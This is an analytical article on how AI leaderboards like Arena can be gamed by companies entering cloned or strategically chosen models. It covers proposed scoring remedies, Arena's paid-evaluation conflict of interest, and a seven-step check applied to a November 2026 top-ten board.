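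Those boards have fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, so luck has more influence there. Gains on the main text board were much smaller. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing, since few others have scores close to theirs.

An operator can ban duplicate entries, but the ban is hard to enforce. Arenas usually can't inspect proprietary models, and a company could alter a copy just enough to make it count as new. Companies also have honest reasons to enter closely related models, such as the same model at two prices.

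### Asking companies to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy that does not require the operator to know which entries are clones. They call it You-Rank-We-Rank, and they adapted the idea from academic peer review, where authors can rank their own papers. It has four steps:

1. Each company submits a ranking of its own models in advance.
2. The arena collects votes and fits Bradley-Terry scores as usual.
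3. For each model, the arena looks at its score and the scores of all models that the company ranked above it, and gives the model the lowest of these.
4. The arena sorts all models by these corrected scores.

Suppose a company enters two copies of a model whose true score is 1,500, and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 1 scores 1,506 and copy 2 scores 1,494, nothing changes. If copy 1 scores 1,494 and copy 2 scores 1,506, the arena lowers copy 2 to 1,494. In both cases the company's best published score is the one copy 1 earned, the same as if it had entered only copy 1. The second copy doesn't help because the company has to rank the copies before it sees their scores.

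The mathematical guarantee is approximate. With enough models and enough votes per pair, a company can gain only a tiny amount by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once. This gain comes from the new-competitor effect and shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair. In the simulations, clones gained almost nothing on average under this rule, even with five copies, though a few models on the smaller boards rose by up to two places.

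The rule can also make the ranking more accurate, because companies know things about their own models that can't yet be learned from the votes. If every company ranks its models correctly, the rule cannot increase the largest error in any score. In the simulations, it brought the ranking closer to the true order on all six boards, often by dozens of swaps between neighbouring models. The advantage disappeared when the companies' own rankings had about as many pairs in the wrong order as there were models on the board.

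That benefit depends on companies ranking their models honestly, and they sometimes have a reason not to. Suppose a company has a proprietary model and a slightly weaker open one. Neither can lead the main board, but the open model could lead the board for open models. If the company ranks the proprietary model first, an unlucky score for that model would pull the open one down too, so the company does better to rank the open model first. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each board, which removes this incentive when a company has entered each model once. Two models could then appear in a different order on different boards, which may confuse readers.

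Honest companies can also misrank their own models. A second variant of the rule therefore applies the company's ranking only where the confidence intervals of two models overlap, and otherwise follows the votes. Private testing helps because a company can use it to find out which of its models is better, and the arena can then rank them on fresh votes.

Companies with many similar models are also at a disadvantage. If a company enters ten equally good models, each with a standard error of 6 points, the arena gives the last model on the company's list the lowest of the ten scores, which is about 9 points too low on average. The company's first choice is unaffected, but if the cheapest model is last, readers interested in it would see a misleadingly low score.

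The most serious gap is that the proof assumes all models enter at once, while companies add models to a live board every month. Hays and colleagues note that a company could enter one clone, wait for its score, and then enter another ranked above it. Earlier scores don't limit a model at the top of the list, so the company could repeat this until one copy got a high score by luck. An operator can't forbid companies from ranking new models first, because new models usually are better, but it could limit how many models each company may enter in a given period. The earlier table suggests that even a loose limit would help, since the best of three equal entries gains about half as much from luck as the best of ten.

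Arena's rules do not ask companies to rank their own models.

### Entering a weaker model to help a stronger one

Clones help a company through luck, so their value falls as votes accumulate. In strategic nomination, a company raises its model's rank by entering other models that its model beats more easily than rival models do. This tactic can work with any number of votes.

It works because Bradley-Terry rankings are linked to the Borda count, an old voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each candidate a voter ranks below it. When every pair of models has met equally often, sorting models by Bradley-Terry score gives the same order as sorting them by total wins, which is the Borda order. Hays and colleagues include a proof. The Borda count is known to be open to this kind of manipulation, which is why Fleisig and colleagues tested it on arena rankings.

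Suppose 100 voters choose between models A and B, and 55 prefer B. The maker of A then enters a third model, C. The 45 voters who prefer A rank the models A, C, B. The 55 who prefer B rank them B, A, C.

| Model | Points from the 45 | Points from the 55 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 55 | 145 |
| B | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| C | 45 | 0 | 45 |

Adding C put A in the lead, though 55 of the 100 voters still prefer B to A and none have changed their mind about those two models. A's supporters placed both A and C above B, while B's supporters placed C last.

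Real cases are less extreme, but A can still rank first with smaller margins. If voters choose B over A 55% of the time, A over C 70% of the time, and B over C 55% of the time, then with 100 comparisons per pair A has 45 + 70 = 115 wins and B has 55 + 55 = 110.

If voters followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, this couldn't happen. B would be stronger than A, so it would also beat C more often than A does. Strategic nomination therefore depends on differences in taste that a single score per model can't represent. For example, C might be an older version of A that loses to A on nearly every question but has a style many people prefer to B's.

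Fleisig and colleagues tried this on the same 55 models as in their other tests. For each target model, they found the model whose copies would help it most, added up to ten copies with the same results, and refitted the ranking. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, and most were between one and seven. The search for all 55 models took less than five minutes on one processor. Adding copies and choosing prompts that favoured the target raised one model by 45 places, but only nine models rose by more than ten.

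The method probably exaggerates the gains. With about 67 votes per pair, a model's recorded win rate against any one opponent is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. A search for the most helpful of 54 models will therefore tend to find one that lost to the target partly by chance, and copying its results ten times repeats those chance losses. A real copy would start with no votes, and its results would come from new ones. Ten copies are also a much larger share of a 55-model board than of Arena's text board, which has almost eight times as many models.

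Companies may be causing this effect without meaning to. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time from the real data and found that a single family could shift another model by one to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random explained some of these shifts but not all. Some models ranked higher because of others in their family. Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, ranked two places higher when other Claude models were present.

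Before publishing a leaderboard, its operator can recalculate each model's rank without the same company's other entries and report any model that moves by more than chance would explain. Such a model may well be good, but its rank depends on which other models its company entered.

### Counting wins by weaker models for less

Limiting how many similar models a company can enter at once is the simplest defence. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a change to the scoring, based on a variant of the Borda count that Nauru uses in its elections. Under the ordinary Borda count, each step up a voter's list is worth one point. Under the variant, first place is worth 1 point, second 1/2, third 1/3 and so on, so adding weak candidates to the bottom of the list hardly changes the totals at the top.

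Arena voters don't rank all the models, so the researchers had to adapt the rule. They first ranked the models by how many others each one beat head to head. Each win then got a weight that depended on the winner's rank r:

weight = (1 − β) + β / r

When β is 0, every win counts equally, as in the usual ranking. When β is 1, a win by the tenth-ranked model counts a tenth as much as a win by the first. The table shows how much ten copies could raise a target model at each value of β. The last column measures agreement with the usual ranking, with 1 meaning the same order.

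| β | Largest gain | Average best gain | Agreement with the usual ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a β of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain almost in half and leaves the average about the same. Most models can therefore still make small gains, such as the three places a company would be trying to climb on a crowded board. The full version of the rule is worse than the usual ranking on average.

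The new rule also changes the ranking when nobody is manipulating it. An agreement of 0.946 means that about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models swap order. The changes favour models that are already near the top. At a β of 0.75, a win by the 50th-ranked model counts about a quarter as much as a win by the leader, so surprising losses lower the leaders' scores less. It would also be harder for a strong new model to climb after an unlucky start. The researchers chose the setting on the same data they used to test it, and they leave the rule's effect on coordinated voting to future work. An operator could calculate the ranking both ways and investigate the models whose places differ most, without adopting the new rule for the published board.

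### Selling evaluations to the companies on the board

Arena would have to impose these limits, and it may be earning money from the companies they would restrict. In September 2025, it began selling a service called AI Evaluations, which gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's voters. The business has grown quickly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
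| December 2025 | Revenue reaches $30 million a year |
| January 2026 | Arena raises $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | Revenue reaches $100 million a year |
| October 2026 | Arena raises $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion |

The revenue figures are from *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, by Constantin, Roof and Drew, which reported the January valuation, and the October figures are from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). All the revenue figures are annualised, meaning they project recent sales over a full year. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has said that customers pay for what they use, so the income is not guaranteed to recur. The investment research firm Sacra observes that this ties Arena's growth to how actively AI companies test and release models.

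A company that earns more when its customers test more has a financial reason not to cap private testing at three versions. It also has a reason not to offend its largest customers, who are likely to be the companies at the top of the leaderboard. Credit rating agencies face a similar conflict because bond issuers pay for their own ratings.

The service may also widen the data gap that Singh and colleagues described. According to Constantin, Angelopoulos sees Arena as competing "for the same dollar" as companies that sell human feedback for refining AI models. Paying customers learn what voters like and can use this to make their next model more popular with the same voters.

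None of this is evidence that Arena has changed a score for a customer. The data in *The Leaderboard Illusion* end in April 2025, five months before the paid service began, so they can't show whether paying companies get better treatment. Arena also has a strong reason to protect its reputation, because the analysis would be worth much less if people stopped believing the ranking. When it announced the October funding, it argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use and presented itself as filling that role, as IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

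Arena is also well placed to set strict rules. AI companies routinely cite its ranking when they launch models, and Yupp, which Constantin describes as the only other start-up of its kind, closed in March 2026. A developer that disliked a stricter rule would have few alternatives.

A record for each listed model is the most useful thing an operator in this position can publish. It would give the number of versions the company tested privately, the number of comparisons they received, whether the company is a paying customer, and how much of the score comes from votes cast after release. Companies might object that the number of versions reveals something about their development process, but the operator could wait until after the launch to publish it. Readers could then allow for luck when comparing scores. If the record showed ten versions with 3,300 test votes each, and a score that still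 included those votes, they would know that a lead of 5 points meant very little.

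## Judging a published ranking step by step

Arena publishes no such record, and very few readers have access to a vote log. Readers can still judge fairly well how far to trust a ranking by making seven checks on public information.

| Step | A bad sign | An innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Group the models whose intervals overlap | The leader has the widest interval near the top | It is new and has few votes |
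| 2. Work out how many votes would reverse the first two | A few hundred would do it, and the latest votes favour one model far more than earlier votes did | Good models often have close scores, and visitors' questions change |
| 3. Check that the ranked version is on sale | Nobody can buy it, or its label differs from the product's | The company is releasing it in stages |
| 4. Count the company's entries | Several near-copies have scattered scores | Customers want different prices and speeds |
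| 5. Compare the model's places on other boards | Its lead comes from one language or subject, or disappears when the arena corrects for style | It really is better at that subject, or its longer answers explain more |
| 6. Compare with a ranking built another way | The other ranking puts it far lower | The two rankings test different skills |
| 7. Check what the operator publishes | Vote totals or scores change without explanation | The operator removed spam |

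The table below shows the top ten of Arena's text board, as IT之家 published it on 30 November 2026. The scores match those on Arena's page dated 22 November. The bracketed labels show how much reasoning a model does before it answers. The last column applies Arena's rule for the rank spread to the rounded figures.

| Place | Model | Company | Score | Votes | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
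| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,255 | 1–4 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1,520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 1–4 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1,512 ± 8 | 5,611 | 1–10 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1,512 ± 6 | 17,102 | 1–8 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 3 to below 10 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,277 | 3 to below 10 |
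| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,109 | 3 to below 10 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 ± 8 | 5,842 | 3 to below 10 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 ± 5 | 22,920 | 3 to below 10 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,030 | 4 to below 10 |

### Step 1: group the models

Carbon's interval of 1,517 to 1,537 overlaps those of Argon, Neon and Muse Wonder, so these four models form the top tier. The second tier starts with Claude Opus 5.5 and extends past tenth place.

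Merging every pair that overlaps would put all ten models in one tier. Carbon overlaps Muse Wonder, and Muse Wonder overlaps Opus 5.5, but Carbon doesn't overlap Opus 5.5. It is better to start each tier from its highest model, as above, and not to give the boundary much weight, because Muse Wonder is only 5 points ahead of Opus 5.5 and the margin on that gap is about 8.

Comparing models in pairs is more precise. Carbon leads Neon and Muse Wonder by 15 points each, which exceeds the margins of about 13 and 12 on those gaps, so the votes do favour Carbon over both. Its 7-point lead over Argon is within the margin of 11.

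Carbon also has the fewest votes and the widest interval in the top ten. A new model's first score often includes some luck. Argon's score was 1,525 when it took first place, according to 杨 (2026), *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. By late November, Argon's score had fallen to 1,520, a drop almost as large as Carbon's current lead.

### Step 2: count the votes

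Dividing the 7-point gap by 347 gives the extra votes needed to reverse the first two places, as a share of a model's comparisons: 2.0%. That is about 86 extra votes against Carbon or about 580 for Argon.

Voting against Carbon, the easier method, may no longer be possible, because Arena seems to have almost stopped showing the model. IT之家 listed Carbon with 4,273 votes two weeks before 30 November, when it had 4,255. Its total on the web development board also fell slightly, from 2,120 to 2,091.

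Argon gained 8,077 votes between the two tables, so a campaign could have used that route. An outsider can test for one by estimating the score that the new votes alone imply:

score from new votes ≈ current score + (old votes / new votes) × change in score

Argon had 20,779 votes and 1,522 points in the earlier table. The new votes imply a score of 1,520 + (20,779 / 8,077) × (−2), or about 1,515, with a margin of roughly 8 points and a few more for rounding. If 580 of the new votes had been one-sided votes for Argon, the implied score would have been about 25 points higher. There is no sign of a campaign that large in the public figures, but a campaign of 100 votes would be too small to detect from them.

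A large change between two versions of a table does not prove manipulation. On the web development board, Claude Fable 5.2 (xHigh) went from 1,838 points on 1,215 votes to 1,822 on 2,159 votes, and its lead over second place shrank from 23 points to 2. The new votes alone imply a score of about 1,801. The simplest explanation is that its early votes happened to favor it.

### Step 3: check the version on sale

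On 28 October 2026, Google was giving Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that they worked on cyber defence. Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

Carbon is therefore on sale, but it is unclear how many of its votes came before its release. 杨 dates its arrival on the leaderboard to 29 October, while IT之家 first lists it in the week of 9 to 15 November. Both dates fit Arena's two-week limit on listing a model before its release. If the earlier date is right, many of Carbon's votes probably came before its general release, and almost none have come since mid-November. If the later date is right, most could have come after the release, since Argon's total shows a model can collect 4,000 votes in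 a week.

A buyer should also check the reasoning setting. On 23 November IT之家 listed Neon as "High" with 1,513 points and another Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, as "High" with 1,490. A week later both were listed as "xHigh", with 1,512 and 1,490. Both scores would be unlikely to stay almost the same if the setting had really changed, so Arena or Google probably corrected the labels. A customer who chose Neon at "High" because of the first table may therefore have bought a different setting from the one that was scored.

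The version matters because a company can enter one that customers can't get, as Meta did with Llama 4. The version Meta released ranked 260th on Arena's leaderboard of 22 November 2026, though many stronger models have come out since its release in April 2025.

### Step 4: count the entries

Anthropic has six of the top ten places, Google three and Meta one. The next five places on Arena's page also belong to these companies. Two of those five are Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 without the "High" label, each 7 points below its "High" version.

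The Opus pairs help customers see how little the extra reasoning adds to voters' preference. They also give Anthropic more chances at a lucky score, though that hardly matters because each "High" version has tens of thousands of votes. Luck matters more for Google's three models. If they were equally good, their highest score would be about 3 points too high on average.

The order of related entries can help to tell luck from progress. Arena's board lists six dated versions of an Amazon model called "amazon-nova-experimental-chat".

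| Version | Place on 22 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2025 | 235 |
| 20 October 2025 | 232 |
| 10 November 2025 | 216 |
| 10 December 2025 | 182 |
| 10 January 2026 | 157 |
| 10 February 2026 | 125 |

If the six versions were equally good, they would finish in this exact order by chance once in 720 times, so Amazon was almost certainly making progress. It may have made the model better or learned what arena voters like. The word "experimental" is also a reason to check whether customers can buy the model.

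A company may have good reason to enter models that cannot top the overall ranking. Hays and colleagues give the example of the open models that OpenAI released in August 2025, which were clearly weaker than its main products but could still compete for first place among open models.

### Step 5: look at the other boards

Carbon's lead over second place falls from 7 points to 1 on software questions, according to Arena. Carbon also ranks far below first in web development. The table compares the two boards for seven models that IT之家's report of 30 November lists on both.

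| Model | Text score | Web development score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 1,769 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | 1,765 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 1,820 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 | 1,822 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,488 | 1,658 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1,484 | 1,671 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,483 | 1,683 |

Only the order of the models can be compared between boards, not their scores. Both boards put each of the first four models above each of the last three, so those 12 pairs are in the same order on both. Only one of the other nine pairs is. So the text board separates strong models from weaker ones well, but its order within a close group is a poor guide to the order in web development.

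In most of those reversals, the votes hadn't clearly separated the models' text scores. Two reversals are clear on both boards. Voters prefer Carbon to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 in chat, but prefer both Claude models to Carbon for building websites. Anthropic entered the Claude models at different reasoning settings on the two boards, which may explain part of the difference, but a 50-point gap is too large to ignore.

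The agent board also has a different order. Claude Fable 5.2 is first there, and 杨 puts Carbon fourth and Argon eleventh.

Language boards are often too small for this check. On a French board that Arena published in December 2025, without a correction for style, the top model had 179 votes and a score of 1,503 ± 47. Its possible ranks ran from 1st to 38th. A model that falls twenty places on such a board may be no worse in French than in English. Unless a language's board has several thousand votes per model, the buyer needs their own tests to tell whether Carbon leads in that language.

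It also helps to check whether the ranking corrects for style, because a correction can move a leader several places, as it did Gemini 2.5 Pro on Scale AI's Showdown. Such corrections usually cover length and formatting but may leave out speed. *Gemini 4 Neon shows how speed skews arena scores* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an analysis of Agent Duel, another site with blind comparisons. The analysis found that speed swayed votes nearly as much as ability, largely because people often voted before the answers had finished. Neon produced 127 tokens a second and Carbon produced 46. If Arena's voters behave the same way, Neon ranks higher than its ability warrants, but Carbon does not. However, Showdown's voters preferred answers that took longer to load, so the effect may depend on the site.

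### Step 6: compare with another kind of ranking

*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models on fixed tasks. On 28 October, Carbon came first on the company's Intelligence Index with 59 points, 9 ahead of Argon, and led on four of the index's nine tests. These results are better evidence than the arena's for ranking Carbon above Argon, which is also a Google model. They predate Claude Fable 5.2's arrival on Arena's boards, so they can't show whether Carbon is ahead of that model.

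The same company's tests of particular skills disagree more with Arena's text board. As a coding agent, Carbon scored 59, second to Claude Opus 5.5 at 62. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, it scored 1,609, behind Muse Wonder at 1,659 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,678. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 27th on Arena's text board. But Arena measures whether visitors like an answer, while AA-Briefcase measures the quality of a long piece of work.

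Some faults are also hard for visitors to see, and a confident wrong answer can easily win a vote from someone who doesn't know the right one. Artificial Analysis measured how often models give false answers when they should admit ignorance. This hallucination rate was 4% for Argon, 11% for Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives only partial evidence on how well arenas agree with other measures. Different groups of voters can agree on a clear leader, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro led both the mid-2025 Arena votes and Prolific's paid panel. Both measure preference, so their agreement doesn't show that the preferred answers are correct.

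A high correlation with an automated test can be weaker evidence for a ranking than it looks. ArenaHard uses questions from Arena, so its 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking is not an independent check. A correlation across hundreds of models also depends mostly on the wide gaps between old and new models, so it is little help in judging the order of the top ten.

A big gap between a model's arena rank and its results on scored tasks needs an explanation. The company may have tuned the model to please voters, or the tasks may not measure something people value, such as clear writing.

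### Step 7: check what the operator publishes

Arena does fairly well on its method, since outsiders can see its ranking code, part of its data and a log of changes since July 2025. But the log doesn't always give reasons. On 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from 1 July onwards, and the entry doesn't explain why. An operator might drop a model's early votes to favour its maker, or because the maker has since changed the model and the old votes are misleading. The entry doesn't list the text board, so the text score presumably still includes the June votes.

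Arena publishes much less about the votes it removes, but readers can sometimes detect removals by comparing copies of a board from different dates. For example, four models in the top ten had fewer votes on 30 November than on 16 November.

| Model | 16 November | 30 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4,273 | 4,255 | −0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 45,469 | 45,277 | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 84,375 | 84,109 | −0.3% |
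| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 64,260 | 64,030 | −0.4% |

Models from two companies lost similar proportions of their votes, which looks more like a general clean-up than a decision about one model. The other models probably lost votes too but gained more than they lost. A campaign against one model would more likely have caused a large drop in that model's total. Still, outsiders can't tell whether the removed votes were spam, duplicates or honest votes that a filter caught by mistake.

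Digests can also create false alarms. IT之家 reported on 23 November that Claude Opus 4.8 had left the text board and on 30 November that it had entered in 30th place. The model had probably just slipped to 31st for a week, since IT之家 seems to cover only the first thirty places and the model returned with the same 1,482 points it had on 16 November, when it was 27th. A reader could mistake this for a company withdrawing a model and re-entering it to try for a better score.

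Private tests are the largest unknown, because Arena does not publish how many variants were tested for each listed model. If Google had tested ten equally good versions of Carbon, listed the top scorer, and kept its score from the test votes, luck would account for about 8 points, more than Carbon's lead over Argon. There is no evidence that Google did this, and Carbon's lead over Argon on the Intelligence Index suggests a real difference.

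### The verdict on this board

The board is evidence that Arena's voters slightly prefer Gemini 4 Carbon's answers to those of every other model in the top ten except Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon's 20-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 means that it wins about 53 out of 100 comparisons against it. Google's two best models are level or nearly level on the board, but outside tests make it likely that Carbon is better. The public figures show no sign of a large voting campaign.

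The board does not support any order among the models ranked fifth to tenth. It does not show that Carbon is the best model for programming, and the web development votes show that it isn't the best for building websites. The board also doesn't show which model is best in French or Polish, and it measures whether people like the answers, not whether the answers are true. Carbon's exact score is less certain than its margin suggests, because almost no new votes have arrived since mid-November and the number of private versions is unknown.

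For someone choosing a chat model, cost may matter more than the order of the top few models. According to Arena, a typical task costs 5 cents with Carbon, 3 cents with Argon and 1 cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash ranks 11th with 1,498 points, and Carbon would beat it in about 54 comparisons out of 100.
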